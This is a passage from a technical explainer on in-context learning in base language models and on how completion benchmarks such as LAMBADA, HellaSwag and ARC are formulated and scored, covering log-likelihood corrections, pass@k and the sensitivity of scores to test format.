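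It also blurs the line between recognising and learning. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be matching the new labels to concepts it learned in pre-training, which would be an advanced form of recognition. A model that learns from the prompt that "1 means positive" still relies on an existing ability to tell good reviews from bad ones.

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, measured how much of the benefit of examples remains without correct labels. They used Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion weights. The models had to judge whether a solution to a school maths problem was right, which of two replies to a user was better, or whether an answer to a question about a common misconception was true. The share of the benefit that random labels recover is:

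(accuracy with random labels − zero-shot accuracy) / (accuracy with many correct examples − zero-shot accuracy)

Two randomly labelled examples recovered between 53% and 93%, depending on the dataset. For comparing replies, one randomly labelled example came within one point of correctly labelled examples. For maths solutions, accuracy reached at most about 61% with random labels and about 68% with 16 correct ones. Half of the random labels were "True" and half "False", so some of the gain may have come from correcting a tendency in the model to favour one word.

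On a fourth dataset, where the model had to guess the gender of a blog's author, examples with random labels did significantly worse than no examples. The model already scored about 75% without examples and only 78% with many correctly labeled ones, so there was little to gain.

Shrivastava and colleagues recovered more of the gap, 83 to 100%, by using the model's own predictions as the labels in the next prompt, repeating this, and making the predictions logically consistent. For instance, two solutions with different numerical answers can't both be right. For the questions about misconceptions, however, the consistency rule used information about which answers shared the same correct label, so that result is less impressive. The conditions were also favourable because the labels were balanced and no irrelevant feature was more conspicuous than the truth. They report that such methods do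 significantly worse in more realistic settings, which they left to a follow-up, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026).

### What happens inside the network

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., Anthropic, 2022) described induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Suppose a story mentions "Tamsin Oakley" and later repeats "Tamsin". A head in an early layer has already marked "Oakley" as a token that came after "Tamsin". The induction head finds the token with that mark and raises the probability that "Oakley" comes next.

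Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models also suddenly get better at using long contexts. They measured this by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In small models, removing the heads took away much of this improvement. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened at the same time.

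Simple copying can't complete "Marie Curie was", because "Polish" doesn't appear in the prompt. Two papers from 2023 found something closer to a representation of the task. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel and colleagues gave a model a few examples, such as countries with their capitals, and recorded its internal activity at the last token before the answer as a vector, or list of numbers. They then inserted this vector while the model processed a new question with no examples. The model did the task with most of the accuracy it had when given examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, by Todd and colleagues, traced similar vectors to a small number of attention heads. Adding the vector for "give the opposite" could make a model produce an antonym even in the middle of ordinary prose.

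In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors by switching each kind off in a range of models. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models, and much less on induction heads. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, so copying may be a step towards the more abstract mechanism. These results disagree with the earlier work partly because that work defined in-context learning by how well a model predicts the 500th token, rather than how well it answers a question after a few examples.

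*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) connects these interventions to the Bayesian account by treating an added vector as a change in a concept's starting probability, and examples as evidence for the concept. In the Curie example, a vector that multiplied the starting odds of a list by 18 would have the same effect as one more example.

### The implied author

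A prompt also contains evidence about who is writing. If a child's page of sums already has two wrong answers, a good prediction for "347 + 586 =" gives some probability to 833, the result of forgetting to carry the 1 into the hundreds. A model that can add may therefore produce a wrong answer when the earlier answers on the page make one likely.

Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a language model can infer the beliefs and goals of a text's likely author and continue the text accordingly. *Simulators*, an essay published the same year under the name Janus, compared a base model to a simulation that can produce many different characters. On this view, it is a mistake to attribute a character's ignorance to the model as a whole.

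In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on a large amount of code, with prompts containing programs with subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after these than after correct programs. The difference was greater in larger models, and it remained when the prompt asked for correct code. This needn't conflict with the small effect of random labels. Labels that are right half the time still make the task clear, while a series of plausible but faulty programs suggests a careless programmer.

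Even a prompt with no mistakes may have an implied author who writes poorly. An exam question on its own could come from a textbook with a solutions section or from a forum where people guess. Adding the start of a careful solution makes the textbook more likely, so the model's answers may improve even though the prompt contains no new information about the problem.

### Two tokens and a chicken

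Each token of a response becomes part of the text the model is continuing, so the beginning of an answer can have a large effect on the rest. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, using Olmo-3-7B, the smaller Olmo 3 base model, and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Their prompt asked for a step-by-step solution and then reminded the model where to put the answer, but had no full stop at the end. The model often added the missing full stop. Half of its correct responses began with a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14% of its incorrect ones.

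The model might have opened this way more often on easy problems. Wang and colleagues therefore started every response with the same two tokens (a full stop with a blank line, then "Okay") and let the model write the rest. Accuracy rose from 42% to 78%, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. Reinforcement learning on the same base model had reached 75%, largely by making such openings more frequent.

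In one math problem, 834 students, two thirds of a school, take music, and the model had to find the total number of students. When the response began with "Answer", the model immediately gave the wrong number, 1002. When it began with "Okay", the model worked through the problem in 335 tokens and got the correct answer, 1251.

Wang and colleagues chose the opening without looking at the correct answers. They listed 20 openings of one or two tokens that the model was likely to produce. With each opening, they sampled 16 responses to each of 30 training problems, then picked the opening for which the final answers agreed most often. In a wider search of 500 openings, the best scored only 1.1 points higher than the one they had picked. They used the same method to pick "Alright," for Qwen3-14B, which raised the model's score from 72% to 87% but slightly lowered its score on a programming test.

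The opening cue made single attempts succeed more often, but it hardly changed which problems Olmo could solve at all. With 16 attempts per problem, Olmo got at least one right answer on 94.0% of them without the cue and 95.4% with it.

"Okay" also led to longer responses, 6,700 tokens on average instead of 4,800, and a model may do better because it has more room to work. But some other openings produced responses about twice as long as those after "Okay" and scored lower than no fixed opening. Wang and colleagues also cut off all responses at the same number of tokens and counted only answers given by then, and the responses that began with "Okay" did better at cutoffs of 1,000 tokens or more. Length alone can't explain the gain, though part of it may still come from the model using the available space instead of answering at once.

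The likely source of the effect was the mid-training data, where "Okay" opened 83% of the artificially generated reasoning texts. To test this, Wang and colleagues repeated part of Olmo's mid-training, using 10 billion tokens, on three versions of the same data. One was unchanged. In the second, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. In the third, they also replaced "Question:" with "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in a collection of short questions and answers. These are the resulting scores on MATH-500, in per cent:

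| Opening of the response | Unchanged data | "Okay" becomes "chicken" | "Question:" also becomes "Okay," |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fixed | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Blank line, "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| Blank line, "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |

With the unchanged data, the opening "Chicken" led the model to invent a problem about chicken nuggets. After the replacement, it led to a careful solution, although the model still used the word for birds and food elsewhere. Accuracy without a fixed opening also rose, so the edited data had some other effect, but this was much smaller than the 35-point gain with "Chicken". After a full mid-training run of 100 billion tokens, accuracy with "Chicken" reached 76.9%, compared with 18.2% when the data was unchanged.

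"Okay" still worked after it was removed from mid-training, probably because it had already improved accuracy before that stage. But the model almost never produced it unprompted. The third version of the data gave "Okay" a new association, and the model responded to it by writing an unrelated question.

Instructions can get their effect in the same way. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the mid-training data. Accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%, about the same as with "Think step by step". An instruction that improves a base model's answers may therefore work partly because of the texts it usually appears in, not only because of its meaning.

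The model's internal activity also fits the idea that the opening selects a kind of document. After "Okay", it became more like the activity that reasoning texts from the training data produce, and after "Answer", more like the activity that short questions and answers produce. Phrases about checking the work appeared in 97% of responses that began with "Okay", but in only 5% of those that began with "To", which resembled textbook explanations. The model solved only 6.3% of the problems after "Problem", even though that opening moved the activity towards texts about how to reason. In one case, it listed the steps of a solution without calculating anything.

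The rest of the text can also outweigh the cue. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave about 70% accuracy, but inserting it later gave 23 to 30%, less than the 38% without it. Four worked examples in the prompt, with short textbook-style solutions, gave only 38.8%, and adding the opening raised this to 67.5%. For this model, worked examples helped less than starting the response like a reasoning text.

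Whether the method works depends on the training data. Wang and colleagues found no useful opening for Llama-3.1-8B. Without worked examples, the grading program could find no answer in 94% of the model's responses, and no opening they tried raised accuracy above 2%. With four worked examples, the model scored 18.7%, and every opening they tried lowered that score. Olmo's mid-training data contained many reasoning texts with similar openings, so its large gain is weak evidence of what two tokens would do for a base model trained only on web text.

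## How is a completion test built and scored?

The builder of a completion test writes the prompts, decides which continuations to examine, and chooses a rule for scoring them. In the simplest design, the builder removes the last word of a passage and checks whether the model can supply it.

### Supplying the last word

LAMBADA, on which solved examples raised GPT-3's score, measures whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. It is designed so that a reader can guess the word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. In one passage, Julia tells a man that he just has to click the shutter. In the last sentence, he throws away his cigarette and takes the "camera", which is the word the model must predict.

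In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) looked for such passages in unpublished novels, where general knowledge would help little. They discarded a passage if any of four simple language models gave its last word a probability of 0.00175 or more. Two people in turn then had to guess the word correctly from the whole passage. Finally, up to ten others saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each, and the passage was kept only if they all failed. About one passage in 25 got through, leaving 10,022.

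None of the language models tested on these passages in 2016 got more than 1% right. In over 80% of the passages, the missing word also occurs earlier in the text, and almost half of the missing words are names. Much of the task is therefore working out which previously mentioned person or thing fits the last sentence.

Only the novelist's own word counts as correct. "Took the photo" would make sense in the passage about Julia, but it is marked wrong. Paperno and colleagues considered accepting synonyms but decided that judging them for so many passages would cost too much.

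Fill-in-the-blank examples, such as "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob", let GPT-3 infer that the answer should be a single word. But the same format lowered the smallest GPT-3 model's accuracy by almost 20%. Examples apparently help only models that are already fairly good at using them.

### Choosing an ending

HellaSwag presents the beginning of a video caption or how-to article and four possible endings, only one of which is real. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (*HellaSwag*, 2019) built it because SWAG, an earlier test of the same kind, had become too easy. BERT, a Google language model, scored 86.7% on SWAG after training on its questions. It still scored 74.8% when Zellers and colleagues trained and tested it on the endings alone, so the machine-written endings must have differed recognisably from the real ones.

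They therefore generated new wrong endings with a better model, GPT-2's predecessor, and selected them by adversarial filtering:

1. Split the questions at random into two parts, and train BERT on one part to tell real endings from generated ones.
2. In the other part, replace the generated endings that BERT easily recognises with new ones.
3. Split the questions again and repeat until BERT's accuracy stops falling.

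Crowd workers then pointed out wrong endings that seemed realistic, and the team replaced those too. On the finished set of 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6%, while BERT, the best model at the time, scored 47.3%.

The filtering kept endings that fooled a 2018 model, but later models recognise many of them as bad writing. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the 10,042 questions that most developers use. Gemini found wildly implausible wording among the wrong endings of 85% of the questions. One ending recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". Gemini also judged that 8% of the questions had more than one correct ending.

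Chizhov and colleagues then removed the beginnings or replaced them with Latin filler text. About 68% of the models' choices stayed the same, which can happen even when a model uses the beginning, because a good ending can be the best choice with or without it. The change in accuracy is more informative. Without the beginnings, Llama 3.2 1B fell from 62% to about 47%, and Qwen 2.5 32B fell from 84% to about 62%. Guessing would give 25%. So the models use the beginnings, but they can get well over half of their score by recognising which ending is decently written.

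### Three ways to present a question

In HellaSwag the options are already continuations of a text. A quiz question has to be turned into one, and Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compare three ways to do it. For a question about the Earth they would look like this:

| Formulation | Prompt | Continuations scored |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | Question: What is Earth's inner core mostly made of? Answer: | "lava", "molten rock", "a nickel-iron alloy" |
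| Multiple-choice | Question: What is Earth's inner core mostly made of? A. lava B. molten rock C. a nickel-iron alloy Answer: | "A", "B", "C" |
| Hybrid | Question: What is Earth's inner core mostly made of? - lava - molten rock - a nickel-iron alloy Answer: | "lava", "molten rock", "a nickel-iron alloy" |

In the cloze formulation, the model scores each answer without seeing the others. This is close to ordinary text prediction, but it doesn't work for an option like "none of the above", which makes sense only when the other options are visible.

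The multiple-choice formulation shows the model all the options, and since the answers are single letters, answer length can't affect the result. But the model must match the right answer to its letter. Many small models can't do this and score no better than chance, even on questions where they show some knowledge in the cloze formulation. The hybrid formulation shows the options but doesn't require the model to use letters.

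*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a testing standard from the Allen Institute for AI, deals with this by running both the cloze and the multiple-choice formulation and reporting the higher score. It also settles smaller details that could distort a result. For example, most tokenizers use different tokens for a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space, so the "B" in a list of options might not be the same token as the "B" after "Answer:". Gu and colleagues therefore put a space before every letter in the list. They also chose five solved examples for each test by hand and spread the right answers over the letters, because a model might favour A if four of the five answers were A.

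### From log-likelihoods to a choice

In the cloze and hybrid formulations, a program computes the log-likelihood of each option by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

ℓ(a) = Σ ln p(aⱼ | prompt, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of option a. The simplest rule is to choose the option with the highest ℓ(a). But no log-probability is above zero, so an extra token can never raise the sum, and this rule favours short options. Gu and colleagues list three common corrections:

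- **Per token:** ℓ(a) / number of tokens in a
- **Per character:** ℓ(a) / number of characters in a
- **PMI:** ℓ(a) − ln P(a | "Answer:")

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) scoring takes an option's log-likelihood after the question and subtracts its log-likelihood after a neutral prompt with no question in it. The result shows how much the question raised the option's probability.

The choice of rule can decide which answer the model appears to give. Suppose a model assigns these log-likelihoods to the options for Earth's inner core (the numbers are invented):

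| Option | Log-likelihood | Characters | Per character | Without the question | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lava | −4.0 | 4 | −1.00 | −6.0 | 2.0 |
| molten rock | −4.4 | 11 | −0.40 | −5.5 | 1.1 |
| a nickel-iron alloy | −9.5 | 19 | −0.50 | −14.5 | 5.0 |

"Lava" has the highest raw log-likelihood, "molten rock" has the highest score per character, and the correct answer, "a nickel-iron alloy", has the highest PMI. The model and its probabilities are the same in all three cases.

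"Lava" does well on the raw score because it is one short, common word. Dividing by length removes that advantage, but "molten rock" is a familiar phrase whose second word is easy to predict from the first, so its log-probability per character is high whatever the question is. PMI corrects for this by measuring how much the question raises each answer's probability. The question makes "molten rock" only 3 times more probable and "lava" about 7 times, but it makes "a nickel-iron alloy" about 148 times more probable (e⁵).

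Scores per token also depend on the tokenizer. If the three options have 1, 2 and 5 tokens, their scores per token are −4.0, −2.2 and −1.9, and the correct answer has the highest score. If another tokenizer splits "molten" in two and the option's total probability stays the same, the score of "molten rock" rises to −1.5, which is now the highest. Scores per character don't have this problem, but they require a rule for whether the space before the answer counts as a character. Gu and colleagues' standard counts it.

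### Competition between wordings

The correct answer also has such a low raw score because other wordings take probability away from it. A model that has learned what the inner core is made of might write "iron", "iron and nickel" or "mostly solid iron" instead of "a nickel-iron alloy". Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named the problem after the "surface forms", or wordings, that compete for the same limited probability. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model would give much more probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list, so "puddle" may get a higher probability than "whirlpool bath".

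*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the amount of competition as

Σ [P(any wording of the option) − P(the wording on the list)]

where the sum runs over the options. It also gives a condition under which competition can't change the model's choice. Suppose two options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and everything else the model might write has 0.1 in total. Even if all of that 0.1 went to other wordings of the less probable option, it would reach only 0.4. In general, the choice is safe if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the example about Earth's core, the three options have a combined probability of only about 3%, so the other 97% could easily change the result.

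Holtzman and colleagues proposed a version of PMI that takes its neutral prompt from the task itself. To compare "it was crowded" with "it was 3am" as reasons a bar closed, they divide each option's probability after "The bar closed because" by its probability after "because" alone. They tested this method on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes, without solved examples. It gave the best or joint best result on 63 to 87% of the datasets, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33% to 58%.

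To check that competition between wordings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions. Instead of scoring two reasons after "The bar closed because", they scored "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3am so". The model now scores the same words each time, so no wording has an advantage and all the scoring rules give the same result. They concluded that competition was the main reason the other rules did poorly. If so, raw scoring should have improved on the reversed questions, but it improved for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and got worse for three. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden some of the improvement, but the results are not strong evidence that competition explains most of the difference.

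PMI also does worse than simpler rules on some tests. On HellaSwag, the largest GPT-3 scored 77% with per-token scoring and 54% with PMI. Holtzman and colleagues explain that the wrong endings in HellaSwag fit the topic but are strange in themselves. A strange ending is improbable with or without the beginning, so PMI cancels out the difference between it and the real ending. This agrees with what Chizhov and colleagues found when they removed the beginnings.

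On ARC-Easy, a set of easier school science questions, raw scoring was the best rule, with 74% compared with 63% for PMI. Many of the correct answers are stock phrases, so their high probability without the question is a useful hint, which PMI removes. PMI can also give an option a high score merely for being on topic, because it equals the amount by which the option would raise the probability of the question. For example, "a nickel-iron meteorite" might raise the probability of a question about Earth's core almost as much as the right answer does.

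Dividing by length can create the opposite bias, toward longer endings. Chizhov and colleagues found that longer endings tend to get higher average log-likelihoods, because later words are easier to predict with more text before them. Llama 3.2 1B got 72% of HellaSwag questions right when the real ending was the longest, and 59% otherwise. Generated endings are often shorter than real ones, so this bias can raise the score.

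Gu and colleagues compared the rules on 15 base models and chose one for each test. They use PMI for tests with unusual answer wordings, such as OpenBookQA, and per-character scores for HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and several others. For yes-or-no questions they use the raw log-likelihood, since each answer is a single common token. WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, needs no correction because the two options go into the prompt and the model scores the same ending after each, as in the reversed questions about the bar.

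### Accuracy and probability

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the correct option gets the highest score. Because guessing already earns something, test builders sometimes rescale it:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

This puts guessing at 0% and a perfect result at 100%. Llama's 62% on HellaSwag becomes 49%, and its 47% with the beginnings removed becomes 29%.

Accuracy depends only on which option ranks first. Qian and colleagues also use two measures based on how probable the correct answer is. The answer probability is exp(ℓ) for the correct option. The conditional probability divides this by the sum of exp(ℓ) over all the options, so it measures how probable the correct option is relative to the others.

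Answer probability and conditional probability can show progress that accuracy doesn't. In the example about Earth's core, the answer probability is about 0.00007 and the conditional probability is about 0.002. If more training raised the log-likelihood of the correct answer from −9.5 to −7, its probability would grow about twelvefold, but accuracy under raw scoring would still be zero because "lava" and "molten rock" would still score higher.

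Corrected scores can also replace ℓ, but the results are then no longer the model's own probabilities. With PMI, the conditional probability in the example becomes 0.93 and the "answer probability" becomes 148.

### Marking what the model writes

When a question has no answer options, a program has to find the answer in whatever the model writes. A base model may keep writing after it answers and invent another question. Testers therefore set a maximum length. They usually also choose a stop string, such as a new line or "Question:", and the program cuts off the text where that string appears. Ettinger and colleagues allowed the Olmo 3 base models 50 tokens for a trivia question, 512 for a school maths problem and 1,024 for a competition problem.

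For trivia, everything before the cut usually counts as the answer. For mathematics, the solved examples typically end with a fixed phrase, such as "The answer is", and the program takes whatever follows it. If the program can't find the phrase, it may use the last number in the text. Suppose a model correctly works out that a school has 1,251 students and then starts a new problem about a farmer with 40 sheep. Without a suitable stop string, a program using this fallback would extract 40 and mark the solution wrong. The fallback can also give credit to a confused solution whose last number happens to be right.

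The program then compares the extracted answer with the reference answer. Exact match gives 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. The program usually removes differences in capitals, punctuation and number format first, so that "1,251" matches "1251".

For short answers in words, many tests use F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "iron and nickel" and the model writes "mostly iron", half of the model's words are in the reference (precision 1/2) and a third of the reference's words are in the model's answer (recall 1/3). F1 is their harmonic mean:

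F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.4

Both measures need a list of acceptable answers, and these lists are often incomplete, according to Ettinger and colleagues. Both measures also give a lower score to a correct answer if it is longer than the reference. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a text, Google's Gemma 2 scored 71.5 with 9 billion weights but only 14.9 with 27 billion. When Ettinger and colleagues turned the same test into multiple-choice questions, the larger model got 94% right. Its low score on the original version probably reflects the form of its answers, since its comprehension of the texts was evidently good.

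### Pass@k

To score a computer program, the tester runs it on test cases and counts it as correct if it passes them all. Matching words would be useless because two correct programs may have hardly a line in common. Running a program takes little compute, so the tester can easily let the model try several times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct.

One could estimate it by taking k samples per problem and checking whether any is correct, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues, who tested Codex, used a better method. They took a larger number of samples, n, counted the correct ones, c, and computed

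pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all groups of k samples that contain no correct one. If fewer than k samples are wrong, every group must contain a correct one, and the estimate is 1. The tester computes this for each problem and averages the results.

Suppose 2 of 32 samples are correct. Then pass@1 is 2/32, or about 6%. For pass@16, the fraction of 16-sample subsets with no correct sample is (16 × 15) / (32 × 31), or about 0.24, so the estimate is 76%.

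A more obvious formula is 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, which treats the observed success rate as the true one. It gives only 64% in this case, and on average it is too low. For example, suppose a model succeeds half of the time, and n and k are both 2. The true pass@2 is 75%. The two samples contain no correct answer a quarter of the time, one correct answer half of the time, and two a quarter of the time. The obvious formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which averages 62.5%. The formula with combinations gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages 75%. It is unbiased because any k of the n samples are a fair trial of k attempts, and the formula averages over all such trials.

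Pass@k depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. A low temperature tends to help a single attempt, while a higher one makes repeated attempts more varied. Ettinger and colleagues tried different settings on five models to find some that worked well for both single and repeated attempts. They settled on a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.6, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 60% of the probability. On several tests they took 32 samples and reported pass@1 and pass@16. They chose 16 because their reinforcement learning also samples 16 answers to each problem, and pass@16 had seemed to be the limit of what that training could achieve.

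### OlmoBaseEval

A developer needs many such tests, and they must be useful for models of very different strength. OlmoBaseEval, which Ettinger and colleagues built to guide the training of Olmo 3, has 43 tests. To group them, the team collected 23,000 scores from 70 open models. They assumed that two tests measure much the same thing if they rank the models in a similar order, and used a clustering program to group the most similar tests step by step. They then moved a few tests by hand so that each group had a consistent format.

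This gave six groups. One consists of programs with a missing piece in the middle. The table shows the other five, with the average scores of the larger Olmo 3 base model and of Qwen 2.5 32B, a base model of the same size from Alibaba:

| Group | Examples | Scoring | Olmo 3 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | School and competition problems | Written solution, exact match on the result | 61.9 | 64.7 |
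| Code | HumanEval, MBPP | Run the program | 39.7 | 48.3 |
| Science and medicine | ARC, MedQA | Choice of a letter | 74.5 | 82.2 |
| Other multiple-choice | Humanities, everyday physics | Choice of a letter | 85.6 | 89.3 |
| General questions and language | HellaSwag, LAMBADA, CoQA | Log-likelihood of the options, or F1 on a written answer | 79.8 | 68.5 |

The clustering showed that format matters as well as subject. Questions with written answers ranked the models much as cloze questions did, but differently from questions with lettered options. The team therefore made multiple-choice versions of five written-answer tests, using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to generate the wrong options. These versions help to explain the last row of the table, the only one in which Olmo is ahead. Qwen scored 64.9 on SQuAD, a reading test, when it had to write the answers, but 97.9 when it could choose them.

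The team used a separate "Easy" suite for its small trial models, which had at most a billion weights. This suite measures the bits per byte of the correct answer instead of accuracy. In the example about Earth's core, a log-likelihood of −9.5 is 13.7 bits, or 0.72 bits per byte over 19 bytes. For mathematics, the team used solutions written by people. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the reference solutions for code in languages that lacked them.

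Ettinger and colleagues checked that models which did better on the Easy suite also tended to do better on the main one. But bits per byte scores a model on how well it predicts one particular solution, so the problem of competing wordings returns in another form. A model gets no credit for being able to solve the problem by a different method, and it gets some credit for merely having learned the style of textbook solutions.

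The team tried to reduce this effect in a test based on real conversations with chatbots. They trained a small model briefly on a sample of the conversations and looked for tokens whose probability rose sharply. These quick gains probably come from learning the conversations' style, so the team left those tokens out and measured perplexity on the rest.

They also measured how noisy each test was. If a test's scores vary as much between neighbouring checkpoints of one model as they do between different models, the test can't show which model is better. To find noisy tests, they compared the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model with ten other models trained with similar amounts of compute. They dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to switch between answering mostly "yes" and mostly "no". For several other tests, they replaced samples of 1,000 questions with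 the full set.

The team set aside four tests and didn't run Olmo 3 on them until the model was ready for release. On mathematics, Olmo was 2.8 points behind Qwen in the main suite and 11.1 points behind on the held-out test. It led Marin 32B, another open base model, by 12.6 points in the main suite but by only 2.9 on the held-out test. One would expect both changes if the team had partly tuned Olmo to its own suite. But the team held out only one mathematics test, and it contains different kinds of problems from the main suite, so Olmo may just be weaker at those.

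## How much does the score depend on the form of the test?

Meta reported that its open model Llama 3 8B got 78.6% on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. A public leaderboard from the company Hugging Face gave the same model 60.2%. Gu and colleagues collected discrepancies like this one before they wrote their testing standard, OLMES. These are some of the scores they found, in per cent, with their own in the last row:

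| Source of the score | Solved examples | Formulation | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 paper | 0 | Cloze | 49.4 | – |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 25 | Cloze | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3 model card | 25 | Multiple-choice | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| OLMES | 5 | Multiple-choice | 67.3 | 79.3 |

Meta and Hugging Face both used 25 solved examples, so "25-shot ARC-Challenge" describes both tests. The 18-point difference comes mainly from the formulation, since Meta scored letters and Hugging Face scored full answers. The number of examples also matters, as Llama 2 13B gained 10 points between the first two rows, which both use the cloze formulation with per-character scores.

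The form of the test also affects how far apart two models seem. Llama 3 8B leads Llama 2 13B by less than a point on the leaderboard and by 11 points in Meta's test. Gu and colleagues found that the cloze formulation underestimates strong models most. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% when it answered with letters and 69.0% with the cloze formulation, which made its error rate about five times as high.

Weak models, by contrast, do better with the cloze formulation. Of the 15 base models that Gu and colleagues tested, the weakest eight did little better than chance on ARC-Challenge with letters, but clearly better than chance with the cloze formulation. They also used MMLU, a test with four-option questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, to follow OLMo-7B-0424, a model with 7 billion weights, through its training. The model began to handle questions with letters only after training on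 about 400 billion tokens. Anyone testing it only with letters before then would have concluded that it knew nothing about these subjects, although its cloze scores were already well above chance.

This is why OLMES keeps the higher of the two scores. It also fixes which questions to use (a set sample of 1,000 if there are more than 1,500), the exact wording of the prompt, the five solved examples and the blank lines between them. To test how much these details matter, Gu and colleagues changed the punctuation after the letters, replaced "Answer" with "Correct answer", and swapped three of the five examples. For five models on three tests, the average score over the original and altered versions was always within 1.4 points of the original score. Small changes to a natural prompt therefore made little difference here, while the choice between letters and full answers made a difference of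 18 points.

### Letters or full answers

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the two formulations more widely. They tested 22 models with 0.6 to 24 billion weights, half of them base models and half post-trained. These are some of the average accuracies without solved examples, in per cent:

| Test | Letters | Cloze | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 | +36.3 |
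| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 69.4 | 39.7 | +29.7 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 | +23.5 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 58.1 | 65.6 | −7.5 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3 | 78.0 | −17.8 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 | −36.4 |

Lee and colleagues attribute this to the kind of task. A question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense without the list of answers. But the task in HellaSwag is to predict how a passage continues, which is what pre-training teaches a model to do. Turning the passage into an exam question adds a step unrelated to the passage.

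This is plausible, but their cloze prompts may have exaggerated the advantage of letters. They scored "Solar" directly after "Which option best describes a renewable energy source?", with no "Answer:" in between, and a base model may well predict that another question will follow. Adding one solved example, which makes it clear that an answer comes next, raised the cloze score of Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA from 46% to 66% and reduced the advantage of letters from 25 points to 7. On ARC-Challenge, however, the cloze score was still 30 points below the letter score even with ten examples.

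Examples in the prompt also raised HellaSwag scores when models answered with letters, but how much depended on the model. Llama 3.1 8B went from 25%, which is chance, to 54% with ten examples, still far below its 79% with the cloze formulation. The base version of Mistral Small, with 24 billion weights, went from 25% to 82%, close to its cloze score of 83%. Its post-trained version got 86% with letters and no examples, more than it got with the cloze formulation. Which formulation gives the higher score therefore depends on the model, not only on the test.

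Lee and colleagues then trained a small classifier to pick the better formulation for each question, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's HellaSwag score from 78.5% to 83.6%. They conclude that a single fixed format understates what models can do. But by their description, the classifier's input includes the position of the correct answer, which could explain the gain by itself. When answering by letter, the model scored 25.2%, about what it would get by always choosing A. If it did always choose A, the classifier could reach 83.9% (0.252 + 0.748 × 0.785) by picking the letter formulation whenever the correct answer was A and the cloze formulation otherwise. The same calculation for PIQA gives 90.9%, and the reported score is 91.0%.

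### Two setups, two rankings

A developer comparing training data mostly cares about which model does best, but Qian and colleagues show that a poor test can be much worse for some models than for others. They tested 26 models on 80 tasks. The models had 2 billion weights each and the same design, but were trained on different collections of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish text. The study varied eight aspects of the test: the number of examples, the number of prompts, the formulation, the correction for answer length or familiarity, the measure of success, the decoding method, the scale of the scores and the way of averaging them.

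For the six Norwegian models, they give an example of two setups that both use five solved examples and the best of several prompts:

| | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Cloze | Multiple-choice |
| Measure | Accuracy | Probability of the correct answer |
| Correction | None | Per character |
| Scale | Chance is 0, perfect is 1 | Standard deviations from the task's mean |
| Average over | Categories of tasks | Individual tasks |

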